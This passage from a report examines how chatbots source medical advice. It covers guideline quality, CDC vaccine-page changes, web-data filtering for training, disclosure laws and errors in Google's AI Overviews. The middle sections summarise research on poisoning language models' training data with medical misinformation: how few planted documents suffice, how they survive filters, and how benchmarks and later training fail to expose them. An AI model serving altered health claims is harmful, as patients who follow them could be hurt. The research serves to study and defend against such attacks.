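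Guidelines have often scored badly. In 2010 Pablo Alonso-Coello and colleagues combined appraisals of 626 guidelines from 1980 to 2007, made with the first version of AGREE. The average score was 43% for rigour of development and 30% for editorial independence. Methods have improved since then, but even a carefully developed guideline may have few trials to draw on. In 2019 Alexander Fanaroff and colleagues examined 2,930 recommendations from the two main American heart societies. Only 8.5% had the highest grade of evidence, which generally means several randomised trials. About 42% had the lowest, which is mostly expert opinion, but a chatbot can present these as confidently as the best-supported ones.

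For almost 20 years, American doctors could look up guidelines in the National Guideline Clearinghouse, a free government website that set requirements for the guidelines it listed. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, which ran the site, closed it on July 16, 2018, when it had about 200,000 visitors a month, according to the Sunlight Foundation's *Explained* (2018). *New Guidelines Trust Takes Place of AHRQ Clearinghouse* (2018), from the American Academy of Family Physicians, reports that funding cuts forced the closure.

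ECRI, the nonprofit that had run the clearinghouse under contract, launched a free replacement that November, the ECRI Guidelines Trust, with hundreds of guidelines and related documents. ECRI scores each guideline for rigour and transparency against standards from the Institute of Medicine, now the National Academy of Medicine (*ECRI opens access to clinical practice guidelines after National Guideline Clearinghouse defunded*, Becker's Hospital Review). Medical societies take part voluntarily, and no law requires a guideline to pass an appraisal like this before a society publishes it or a chatbot repeats it.

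### How quickly recommendations age

In 2001, Paul Shekelle and colleagues asked experts and searched the literature to see whether 17 American guidelines were still valid. They estimated that half of all guidelines are out of date after 5.8 years, and advised reviewing them every three years. In 2014, Laura Martínez García and colleagues looked at individual recommendations in Spanish guidelines and found that about one in five was out of date after three years.

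Both studies measured how long advice stays valid, but not how old it is when somebody reads it. Nobody seems to have measured that for chatbot users. Advice is also more dated than its publication date suggests, because the evidence behind it is older. WHO's panel held its last meeting on the obesity drugs almost six months before the guideline came out. The guideline covers three GLP-1 drugs, but by early 2025 regulators had approved ten for obesity or diabetes, and companies were developing more than 40 others. WHO calls it a living guideline and promises regular updates.

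### When the official source changes

Recent changes at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, show that newer health advice is not always better than the advice it replaces, although people who worry about outdated advice usually assume it is.

#### The CDC's page on autism

Until November 2025, the CDC's page on vaccines and autism stated that researchers had found no links between vaccine ingredients and autism. The CDC then added text calling the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim". The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC's inaccurate vaccine claims* dates the change to November 19.

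The Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the CDC and is led by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., gave two reasons for the update. It said that studies had not ruled out that infant vaccines cause autism, and that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link. Axios (2025) reports that a spokesman said the update reflected "gold standard, evidence-based science", and that the department was already planning to fund research into a possible connection.

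The American Academy of Pediatrics called the new text false. Its president, Susan Kressly, said that more than 40 studies covering over 5.6 million people show no link (Patient Care Online, 2025).

The department's first reason is weak because no study can prove that a risk is zero, only that any risk is very small. In 2019, Anders Hviid and colleagues published a study of 657,461 Danish children, and the results were consistent with anything from 15% less autism to 2% more after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. That study covers only one vaccine, given after a child's first birthday. But in 2025 Niklas Worm Andersson and colleagues studied aluminium, an ingredient of several infant vaccines, in about 1.2 million Danish children and found no increase in autism either. According to AM 920 The Answer's *CDC website changed to contradict scientific conclusion that vaccines don't cause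 autism*, the revised page cited no new research.

The change also did not go through a process like the one WHO used. CDC officials told CBS News that political appointees in the department had made it without input from the relevant staff (*CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines*). Debra Houry, a former senior CDC official, said she had spoken to several agency scientists and none had known about it.

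The page also contradicted itself. The old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", stayed up with an asterisk and a note saying it remained because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee. Other CDC pages still said there was no link. A search tool could therefore fetch opposite statements from the same website, depending on which passage it picked.

#### The vaccine schedule

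The CDC's list of recommended vaccines normally comes from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, a panel of outside experts. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members in June 2025 and chose new ones. A few weeks earlier, he had withdrawn the recommendation that healthy children and pregnant women receive COVID-19 vaccines, saying no clinical data supported repeated boosters for healthy children. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists continued to recommend the vaccine during pregnancy, because infection is more dangerous then and the mother's antibodies protect the newborn.

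In December the new panel stopped recommending that every baby get a hepatitis B shot at birth, as KFF reported. It kept the recommendation for babies whose mothers have the virus or don't know whether they have it, and left other parents to decide with a doctor. Supporters argued that the other babies face very little risk and that the safety studies were too short. The pediatrics academy still recommends the shot for all newborns. Tests miss some infected mothers, babies can catch the virus from other people, and about 90% of those infected at birth develop a lifelong infection.

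In January 2026 the CDC shortened the whole childhood vaccine schedule, modeling it on Denmark's. The government argued that the United States recommended more vaccines than comparable countries and that a shorter list would help restore trust. Techdirt, a technology news site that strongly opposes the changes, reports a Danish official's reply that Denmark has universal free healthcare and less serious illness from the diseases it doesn't vaccinate against. The site adds that nothing indicated the new panel had asked for the change. The academy published its own, longer schedule. According to KFF, 29 states and the District of Columbia had said by early March that they were departing from at least part of the CDC's schedule.

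The academy and other groups sued. In March a federal judge suspended the changes and blocked Kennedy's appointments to the panel, as Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026) reports. The case depended on the Administrative Procedure Act, which sets out how federal agencies must make decisions. Here the law does require someone to check, but the check is on the officials' procedure, so the judge did not have to decide whether a newborn needs the vaccine.

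The advice has been unsettled since. In response to a legal setback, President Trump signed an order recommending fewer vaccines for most children and asking parents and doctors to space them out, according to Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule*. The government also appealed. On October 6 its lawyer told the appeals court that the March ruling was keeping the panel from meeting (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). One judge said he couldn't tell what authority the lower court's order was based on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*.

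#### How chatbots answered

Nobody seems to have published a systematic comparison of chatbots' answers before and after these changes. A columnist for the conservative website PJ Media (2026) asked ChatGPT whether newborns should receive the hepatitis B vaccine, weeks after the panel had voted to end the universal recommendation. ChatGPT answered yes. The answer matched the academy's advice and the CDC's earlier advice, but one reply isn't enough to determine whether the model had weighed the sources or had not picked up the change.

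A larger test, in February 2025, came too early. Researchers asked five chatbots ten questions on each of five subjects, including vaccines, and judged about half of the answers inaccurate or incomplete, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. Repeating the vaccine questions now would give a rough comparison, although the models have also changed.

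Anyone running such a test must decide what counts as a correct answer. If the graders used the CDC's autism page as their answer key, they would mark down a chatbot that agreed with more than 40 studies. The CDC would also pass almost any source check, since it is a government health agency with a long record of reliable advice. On this subject, an older model with no search tool might do better than a newer one that looks the answer up. For the vaccine schedule, a good answer would probably need to tell parents that the CDC, the academy and their state may disagree, and give the date of each body's advice.

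### Terms for AI products

Guideline makers own the copyright in their text, which gives them some say over how AI companies use it. NICE has the clearest rules. Its ordinary licence lets companies in the UK reuse its content for free, but excludes AI. For AI use, a company needs written permission and a signed licence, and pays a fee if the use is international. It must also get the text through NICE's data feed, according to NICE's application page. This should help keep old versions out of a product, as long as the company keeps fetching updates. The feed doesn't include the British National Formulary, the standard British reference on medicines and doses, which has a different owner.

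NICE offers to have its experts check how a product uses its content "for accuracy and context", but it presents this as a service that companies can request, so a licence doesn't mean that anyone at NICE has read a chatbot's answers. NICE's pages are open to the public, and it would be hard for NICE to prove that a company had trained a model on them without asking.

WHO put its obesity guideline under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy and adapt it for non-commercial purposes if they cite it. Commercial users need permission, and nobody may suggest that WHO endorses their product. The licence terms printed in the guideline don't mention AI. WHO provides the text without warranty and makes the reader responsible for interpreting it.

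Medical societies set their own terms for the use of their guidelines. Oncologists widely use those of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of American cancer centres. In late 2025 the network agreed to make its guidelines available through OpenEvidence, an AI tool for doctors. Such an agreement gives the tool access to the current text, but someone still has to check whether its answers match the guideline.

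## How medical text is selected for training a model

Guidelines and journal articles make up a small part of the text that a language model learns from. Most of that text comes from the open web, and developers use software to select which pages to keep. The leading AI companies publish little about how they select pages, so the best evidence comes from open models, whose makers release their data and methods. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, released an open model called Olmo 3 in late 2025. The model's technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes the selection step by step.

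### Sorting the web

The institute started with 104 snapshots, taken up to the end of 2024, from Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages. The same page often appears in many snapshots.

| Step | What the software tests | Web documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl | Whether the crawler can fetch the page | 252.6 billion |
| Simple rules | Blocked websites, length, odd symbols, repetition, spam phrases, English | 38.8 billion |
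| Exact duplicates | Whether another page has identical text | 12.8 billion |
| Near duplicates | Whether another page is almost identical | 9.8 billion |
| Repeated passages | Whether a long passage also occurs elsewhere | 9.7 billion |
| Topic and quality labels | Which of 24 topics the page fits, and how closely it resembles chosen examples | 9.7 billion |
| Mixing | Which blend of topics gives small test models the best scores | 3.15 billion |

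The simple rules test only the form of a page. An article recommending garlic for tuberculosis passes if it is in English, of ordinary length, free of spam phrases and not from a website on the blocklist.

Removing duplicates can affect medical text in ways the software's designers probably didn't intend. When several pages are almost identical, the software keeps the one the crawler fetched most recently, whatever date the page carries. If a hospital corrects a dose in March and the crawler finds an old copy on another site in June, the software may keep the old copy. Official advice also tends to spread word for word, so the software reduces a thousand copies of it to one, but it can keep a thousand pages of bad advice if each is worded differently.

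### What a quality score measures

The institute trained a small program to score the quality of each remaining page. The good examples were mostly chatbot conversations and answers from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and the bad examples were ordinary web pages. A page scores well if it resembles the good examples more than the bad ones. The program is given no information about which statements are true.

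The score decides how often a page enters training. In one example from the report, the institute drops the bottom 40% of pages on a topic and repeats the top 5% seven times. A clear explanation of a false cure could be among the repeated pages.

Developers of other datasets score different qualities. The labels in *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) rate how sophisticated the material is. *GneissWeb* (2025) filters partly by readability and puts health pages in a separate category because their scores differ from those of the web as a whole. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) covers only medical pages, which range from clinical guidelines to wellness blogs. It sorts them into 15 medical subjects, then rates each page from 0 to 5 for educational value, since a scientific review and an advertisement for the same supplement can fall under the same subject. This should remove a lot of advertising,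 but a well-written, outdated textbook from 1990 would probably still score high.

*Gaperon* (2025), which describes a set of English and French models, is an exception. Its quality rating includes "content accuracy", meaning factual reliability and the use of credible sources. The ratings come from a classifier trained on labels written by a language model, which it reproduced with an F1 score of 75% (100% would be perfect agreement). This may catch crude nonsense, but neither the classifier nor the language model compares claims with the evidence, and both could rate a page with invented references as well sourced.

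People couldn't check documents at the same scale. If one in a hundred of Olmo 3's 9.7 billion web documents concerned health, checking them at five minutes each would take about 8 million hours, or about 4,000 people working full-time for a year.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated planted text and ran it through filters from Olmo 3's pipeline. About 5.5% of the pages containing planted text survived, compared with 7.2% of similar pages with their ordinary text. The filters therefore removed pages with planted text only slightly more often than pages without it.

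### Papers, guidelines and proportions

The institute handles academic documents separately. Its crawler collected 238 million PDFs, mainly from academic sites and paper repositories, and 108 million remained after filtering. The remaining PDFs supply 13.6% of Olmo 3's main training text, while web pages supply 76.1% and Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks supply 0.04%.

The crawler did not bypass paywalls, so it could collect preprints more easily than many journal articles. One filter removes documents that link medical details to a named person, unless the document is of a kind meant for publication. This protects privacy but does not check medical accuracy. Another filter removes documents that are more than 30% tables or more than 20% numbers, so it could discard a dosing chart or the full results of a trial. The bixonimania papers were in English and laid out like research, so they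 would probably have passed the filters.

Commercial developers also license collections from publishers. A licence specifies who may use the text and can keep it up to date, as NICE's data feed does, but it does not determine how much weight the text gets relative to other training text.

To set the proportions, the institute trained many tiny models on different blends, scored them on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and calculated which blend should score best. The benchmarks include MedQA and MedMCQA, two collections of medical exam questions, so medical accuracy has some influence on the blend. But for web pages, the calculation sets weights for whole topics, not individual pages. If health pages help with exam questions, false pages gain weight along with true ones, except for any that the quality score removes.

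Pretraining, the main stage of training, then uses 5.93 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A second stage uses 100 billion tokens that the institute chose more carefully. About 5.9% of these are quiz questions that a language model wrote from Reddit discussions on academic subjects, slightly more than the 5% from scientific PDFs. The institute included the quiz questions because they raised test scores.

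Developers of specialised medical models choose their sources more narrowly, but clinical guidelines are still a small share of the text. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) lists the training text of several such models. Meditron, an open medical model, was trained on 38,000 clinical guidelines containing 117 million tokens and 15.7 million abstracts containing 5.48 billion. The guidelines, which had probably been checked the most, contained about 2% as many tokens as the abstracts.

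### The Alber study

In January 2025, Daniel Alber and colleagues published an experiment in Nature Medicine on what happens when false medical text gets into a model's training data. They trained their own models on altered versions of The Pile, a popular open dataset that includes medical papers. The largest model had about 4 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, which is small compared with the models behind today's chatbots.

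In one test, researchers replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with false text about vaccines. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, this took 2,000 articles, averaging 500 tokens each, and increased the model's harmful content by 4.8%. The same share of Olmo 3's main training text would be almost 120,000 articles of that length.

An increase of 4.8% is modest, and most of the model's answers would have been no worse. It is more worrying that the most popular open benchmarks for medical models could not detect the altered models, according to NYU Langone, the New York hospital where the team works. This is probably because the benchmarks cover all of medicine, so few questions touch the altered subject, and because most of the questions are multiple choice. A model can pick the right option from a list and still write something harmful when it answers freely.

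A later experiment had a similar result with false statements about the spleen. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) gave one model extra training on the false statements and another model the same amount of training on true ones. The two models' scores on a general test of 14,042 questions differed by only 0.2 percentage points. Both scored about 8 points below the original model, so a developer who saw the drop would have had no reason to suspect false content.

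Alber's team also tried checking the answers. They used a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between terms, such as a drug linked to a disease by the relation "treats". Software extracts the medical claims from an answer, looks for each one in the graph and flags those it can't find. In a simulation, this caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Its F1 score of 85.7% implies that about one flag in five was a false alarm. In ordinary use, where harmful answers are presumably rarer than in the test, false alarms would make up a larger share of the flags.

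This is a claim check, as defined above, applied to the finished answer. It works with any model and runs on ordinary computers. But somebody has to keep the graph current, or a true finding from last month will look the same as a made-up one. The check also can't detect when a generally correct dose is wrong for the person asking.

### Results from larger models

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that larger models were no safer from one kind of attack, even though they learn from more text and a fixed number of false pages is a smaller part of it. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and 250 altered documents affected all of them about equally, while 100 were too few. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

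The figure of 250 documents can't be applied directly to medical misinformation. The models learned from those documents to produce gibberish after a particular phrase, and no ordinary web page contradicts that pattern, but a great many true claims about vaccines contradict a false one.

Graf's experiment is closer to the medical case because the team added text that favoured one company's products over a rival's, and one of the three pairs was the vaccine makers Pfizer and Moderna. At 0.001%, the share Alber used, the effect grew with model size. The smallest model favoured the promoted company 3 percentage points more often than an unaltered model did, and the largest, with 1.3 billion parameters, did so 11.2 points more often. This fits Souly's finding better than it first appears to, because the largest model learned from 20 times as much text as the smallest, so the same share meant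 20 times as many altered tokens.

The largest model Tian and Rizoiu tested had 48 billion parameters, only 3 billion of which are active at a time. After training on 1,000 false statements about each fact, the eight models they compared favoured the false answer to direct questions at least 95.8% of the time. The models had already finished pretraining, and the false statements were much more concentrated than they would be in a web crawl. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that sensitivity to bad data also changes during training, which makes it harder to extrapolate from any of these results. Nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment on a model as large as those behind the main consumer chatbots.

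For a product that searches the web, hostile instructions hidden in a retrieved document are often a more pressing problem than deliberate tampering with training data, according to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*.

### How later training hides a false claim

After pretraining, developers train the model further on example conversations and on people's ratings of its answers. Physicians can write example answers, compare two replies or reject a dangerous one, and the 260 physicians who rated answers for OpenAI did this kind of work. These datasets are small enough for people to read, so this may be the first time a doctor sees any of the model's training material. *How to Design, Create, and Evaluate an Instruction-Tuning Dataset*, a tutorial written from a clinical perspective, advises developers to remove every example with harmful content. Neither of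 the disclosure laws discussed below requires developers to involve physicians.

Such training mostly changes which answers a model gives. *When Helpfulness Backfires*, which studies misinformation in medical answers, describes the purpose of this training as shifting a model's outputs rather than giving it new knowledge. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this inside two families of models. They fed a model a false statement, such as one placing Seattle in France, and replaced part of its internal calculation with the matching part from a true statement. Where the swap pushed the model's answer from "false" towards "true", they concluded that the location of the swap helped to store the fact. For Llama 3.1, the maps of these locations before and after later training were almost the same, with correlations of about 0.98 or higher.

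Du and colleagues used simple facts about cities, numbers and Spanish words, and the models also developed some new ways of representing them. The researchers cite a 2024 study that bears more directly on unwanted content. In it, Andrew Lee and others found that training a model to avoid toxic language left the parts that produce such language in place, and the model learned to bypass them.

The same may well be true of a false medical claim. If physicians rate answers to "Do vaccines cause autism?", the model learns to answer that question and similar ones correctly. But a question that looks different, perhaps from a parent planning a baby's appointments, may still lead the model to repeat the false claim it learned from the web.

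The experiments give this some support. In Graf and colleagues' largest model, ordinary later training cut the planted preference from 11.2 points to 2.3. With 100 times as much altered text, it fell from 19.0 to 2.6. Larger models lost a greater share of the preference than small ones. For one style of altered text, no measurable preference remained, which could mean that it was gone or that the test no longer elicited it.

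When Tian and Rizoiu tried to correct models by training them on the true facts, the models' answers recovered, but the decisions that depended on those facts did not. The researchers also trained a model on false Facebook posts about arson in the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Of its 36 answers, 15 included the claim that police had arrested people for arson, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. The claim often appeared without the inflated number from the posts, so a developer who searched only for that number would have missed most of these answers.

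Some developers test for medical misinformation after training. The team behind *Apertus* (2025), an open Swiss model, asked it to confirm mistaken health beliefs that had led to harm in the past. It generally did not, but it performed worse in languages with less training text. The team decided this was no reason to withhold the model.

### What developers must disclose

Anyone can download Olmo 3's training data and search it for a particular medical page. For most commercial models, the public can see only the training data summaries that two laws now require.

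In the European Union, Article 53 of the AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The duty began on August 2, 2025, but companies have until August 2, 2027, to comply for models that were already on the market when it began. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* says that the Commission will not audit the content itself. The EU amended its digital laws in 2026 but did not change this timetable, according to IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53*. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the official template asks for less detail about licensed data. Paid medical journals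 would fall into that category.

When enforcement began, researchers at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin searched for companies' public summaries of their training data. Their report, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), gives most of the summaries a C for transparency. Some were hard to find, and OpenAI had published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. No company had answered the template's question about which websites it crawled.

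California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers systems released since the start of 2022. Developers must disclose information on 12 topics, including the sources or owners of their datasets, whether they bought or licensed them, and whether and why they cleaned the data. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the law sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to rely on its unfair competition law. OpenAI's disclosure names broad groups, such as public material, partner data, information from users and trainers, and synthetic data. xAI's is similarly broad.

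xAI has sued to stop the law. It argues that the state is forcing it to speak, and that even a partial list of sources would help its rivals. California replies that the law asks only for factual, high-level descriptions, which help people compare products. A federal judge refused in March to suspend the law, and an appeals court heard the case on November 18. It had not ruled by November 28, so the duty still applies.

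Neither law requires a company to test whether its training text is true, and the published summaries give almost no information about medical sources. A doctor can't tell from them whether a model was trained on current guidelines or on a supplement seller's blog. Most of the European summaries mention Common Crawl, but AIAL found that they don't give the version, so readers can't tell whether a model was trained on the CDC's autism page from before November 2025 or after.

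## How a chatbot picks its sources when it searches

When a chatbot searches the web before answering, the user can open the pages it links to, unlike most companies' training data. But the links don't show why the software chose those pages or whether the answer came from them.

### One question, step by step

A woman gets the results of a routine blood test and asks a chatbot, "I'm 45 and female, and my ALT is 31. Is that normal?" ALT is an enzyme that leaks into the blood from damaged liver cells.

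A chatbot with a search tool seldom searches for a user's exact words. A language model first rewrites them as one or more short queries. For a woman asking about her ALT level, the query might be "ALT normal range women". If the model shortens it to "ALT normal range", the query no longer specifies her sex, and pages about men will match just as well.

The query goes to an index, a searchable copy of the pages that a search engine has collected. Google maintains its own, while some AI companies pay to use another firm's. ChatGPT's early web search, for example, ran on Microsoft's Bing. The search engine then ranks the matching pages. On health questions, Google's ordinary ranking favours academic and government sites over commercial ones, as Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) explain in *Does the Citation Matter?*

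A page can be thousands of words long, so the software next selects passages from it. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes the most common method. Developers divide documents into chunks and convert each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software then retrieves the chunks whose numbers are closest to the query's. This finds text on the right subject, but a supplement seller's paragraph about ALT can match the query as closely as a hospital's. A chunk can also end just before the sentence that specifies which patients the information applies to.

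Finally, the model writes an answer from the passages and what it learned in training, and the software attaches links. The software can add them while the model writes, or look for matching pages once the answer is finished.

| Step | Who decides | What makes a source good enough |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the question | AI company | No test of sources yet |
| Building the index | Search engine, and publishers that block it | The crawler can reach the page, and it isn't spam |
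| Ranking pages | Search engine | Relevance and the site's reputation, with stricter standards for health |
| Choosing passages | AI company | Closeness to the query |
| Writing the answer | AI company | The passage seems to answer the question |
| Attaching links | AI company | The page seems to match the sentence |

Only the ranking step has a standard specific to health, and the company that sets that standard may not be the one that makes the chatbot.

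Google controls all six steps for AI Overviews, the summaries at or near the top of its search results. Its Gemini models write them from indexed web pages (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining AI Overviews*). Google also decides whether a summary appears at all. In spring 2026, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran 55,393 trending searches for *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) and got an Overview for 26.6% of those about health. Agnoli and colleagues sent Google 3,610 longer health questions in September and got an Overview for 96.4%. Much of the gap is probably due to wording, since Xu and colleagues got Overviews for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions and 9.5% of the others.

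Publishers have less say. During Xu's study, a publisher could keep its text out of Google's AI Overviews only with settings that also removed the page, or the excerpt under its title, from ordinary results. A medical charity that disliked how Google summarised its advice could opt out only by making that advice harder to find. McPhee (2026) reports in *Charity websites hit by rollout of Google AI answers* that charities are losing visitors anyway. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38%, which means fewer people see any cautions on those pages.

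### Licensed journals and approved sites

A company can have its chatbot search a closed collection instead of the open web. In 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool for doctors, signed agreements with the publishers of the New England Journal of Medicine and JAMA to use the full text of their articles. The same year, Microsoft licensed consumer health articles from Harvard Medical School for its Copilot assistant.

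Many journal articles are behind paywalls, and a search tool that can't get past one may find only the abstract. An abstract usually gives the main result but often leaves out which patients the researchers excluded and which side effects were rare. As with training data, free preprints are easier to get than many peer-reviewed articles.

A closed collection keeps out blogs and advertisements, and someone at a journal or medical school has reviewed everything in it. But its contents depend partly on which publishers agreed to a deal. If the best trial of a drug appeared in a journal whose publisher didn't agree, the tool may base its answer on a weaker trial. A famous journal's archive also contains decades of findings that later research overturned and some papers the journal has since retracted, so someone still has to make the software rank a current guideline above a 1998 trial.

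Using a list of approved sites is an easier option. MedlinePlus, the US National Library of Medicine's health website for the public, links to organisations the library considers trustworthy. Agnoli and colleagues used the 476 domains it links to as the list of trusted publishers in their study. The Health On the Net Foundation in Geneva used to certify individual health websites under a code of conduct called HONcode, but closed in 2022.

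A list of approved publishers covers everything they later post, which in the CDC's case would include the rewritten page on autism. A list can also exclude a small patient group that has the best page on a rare disease. AI companies adopt these lists and collections voluntarily.

### The Guardian's investigation of AI Overviews

In January 2026 The Guardian reported that medical charities and other experts had found several of Google's health summaries wrong or misleading. *Google's AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (Health Tech World, 2026) describes one summary that told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Specialists said this was the opposite of the standard advice and could raise patients' risk of dying. Many people with the disease lose weight quickly and need the calories to get through treatment. The summary may have confused the cancer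 with pancreatitis, an inflammation of the same organ for which doctors sometimes recommend a low-fat diet, but this is a guess.

The other main example was liver blood tests. The Overviews listed normal ranges without explaining that they vary with age, sex and ethnicity. Someone with serious liver disease could have mistaken their results for normal and skipped a follow-up appointment. Some of the ranges also differed substantially from accepted medical guidance, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* (2026).

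Google then removed the Overviews for two searches, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about liver function tests. The Guardian reported the removal on Sunday, January 11, and found that "lft reference range" (LFT is short for liver function test) still produced a summary. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) relays this from Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust. Storyboard18 reported that a few hours after the Guardian's report, the reworded searches produced no Overviews either, but Google still offered to answer the same questions in AI Mode, its chatbot-style search. Summaries on cancer and mental health that experts had criticised stayed up.

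In Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026), a Google spokesperson said that the company's clinicians had reviewed the examples and that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate" and was supported by high-quality websites. The statement did not identify those instances. It could be true of some liver test ranges, because a range can match a good website and still mislead a reader to whom it doesn't apply.

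Google had doctors check these answers only after a newspaper sent them in. Removing an Overview for one exact wording also does little when people can phrase the same question in hundreds of ways. Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that when AI guidance harms someone, no record of it exists outside the platform and users have no channel for reporting it. A newspaper can test a few dozen searches, but it can't find out how many people read a bad answer before Google took it down. In June a German court held Google liable for false answers in Overviews (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*).

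### Which sites the Overviews cite

Later in January, news outlets reported that Google's health summaries cite YouTube more than any medical site. The finding comes from *Health-related AI Overviews turn to YouTube 2–3x more than trusted medical sites* (Deda, 2026). Yulia Deda works for SE Ranking, a company whose software helps businesses appear higher in search results, and isn't a medical researcher. SE Ranking published the study on its own website.

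SE Ranking ran 50,807 German-language health searches from Berlin and recorded the results once. More than 82% of the searches produced a Google AI Overview, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Health AI Overviews Cite YouTube More Than Any Hospital Site*. YouTube received 4.43% of the citations in these Overviews, TechSpot reports. According to eWEEK's *YouTube Leads Google AI Overviews Citations for Health Queries*, YouTube ranked only 11th in the ordinary results for the same searches, and academic journals and government health institutions together made up about 1% of the Overview citations.

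YouTube's ranking is less worrying than it sounds. It received less than 5% of the citations, and it is a single domain, while citations to hospitals and clinics are spread across thousands. It hosts videos by hospitals and by people selling cures, so a count of domains can't show how good the cited videos were. Still, Google owns YouTube, and the low share of citations to journals and government bodies is harder to dismiss.

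The American studies found different proportions. In Agnoli's study, websites of the National Institutes of Health, the US medical research agency, received 12.5% of the Overviews' citations, about the same as their share of ordinary results. Compared with ordinary results, the Overviews cited the Cleveland Clinic less (4.7%, down from 8.0%) and Britain's National Health Service less (1.5%, down from 3.1%). The shares of two commercial publishers were slightly higher in the Overviews, at 2.0% rather than 1.4% for WebMD and 1.8% rather than 1.3% for Healthline. The researchers left out video links because they couldn't score them, so their figures can't be used to check the finding on YouTube.

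Both American studies, like the German one, found that Overviews often use different pages from the ones Google ranks highest. Agnoli and colleagues compared each Overview with the top five ordinary results for the same question. The Overviews cited only 44.4% of those results, even though they cited an average of 8.5 sources each. In Xu's study, which covered all subjects, 29.8% of the cited domains did not appear on the first page of results.

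The studies seem to disagree about whether the Overviews' sources are better or worse than ordinary results. Xu and colleagues used credibility ratings of news and other websites on a scale from 0 to 1. The Overviews' sources averaged 0.732 and the links on the first page 0.611, but the first page included many social media links, often near the bottom. When they compared the Overviews with only the top three results, the results scored slightly higher, 0.753 against 0.736. Agnoli's team used only the top five results, because earlier research suggests that people rarely look further. The Overviews' sources did worse on four of six criteria, though the differences were small. For someone who used to click the first or second result, the Overviews' sources are probably slightly worse.

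Agnoli's criteria include whether a page names a qualified author, gives a date, lists references and discloses who paid for it. How well the sources met these criteria had little relation to the quality of the overviews. Overviews whose sources scored better on the two HONcode criteria were only slightly more accurate and complete, with a correlation of 0.10 (1 would be a perfect match). For the other four criteria, the correlation was slightly negative.

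### Whether the cited pages support the answers

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, tested how often the sources that language models cite support their medical answers. Their system, SourceCheckup, checked 58,000 pairs of statements and sources from seven models' answers to 800 medical questions. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of the answers contained something that their sources did not fully support. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half the answers were not fully supported.

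In the team's preprint, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), GPT-4 wrote a question based on each of 1,200 web pages from the Mayo Clinic, the doctors' reference UpToDate and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. Each model tested answered the questions and listed its sources. GPT-4 then split the answers into individual statements and compared each one with every source in the same answer, counting a statement as supported if at least one source matched it.

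Because a language model was grading language models, three doctors checked its work by judging 284 of the pairs. GPT-4 agreed with their majority verdict 88% of the time, about as often as the doctors agreed with one another. Doctors also reviewed 110 statements by the web-searching GPT-4 that the checker had marked as unsupported, and agreed that 105 of them were.

That version of GPT-4 almost always gave working links, while models without a search tool invented many of theirs. But more than a fifth of its answers had no sources, which probably explains a good part of its unsupported statements. Its sources fully supported close to 80% of its answers to questions written from Mayo Clinic pages, but only around 30% of its answers to questions based on the Reddit forum. The Reddit questions are probably closer to what people ask a chatbot at home.

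These models are now old. The two newer studies of AI Overviews give very different results:

| | Wu and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | GPT-4o with web search | AI Overviews, March–April 2026 | AI Overviews, September 2026 |
| Questions | 800 medical questions | Trending searches on 19 subjects | 3,610 health questions, half of them over 30 words long |
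| A statement passes if | Any source in the answer supports it | The Overview's sources support it, even loosely | A page linked to that statement supports it |
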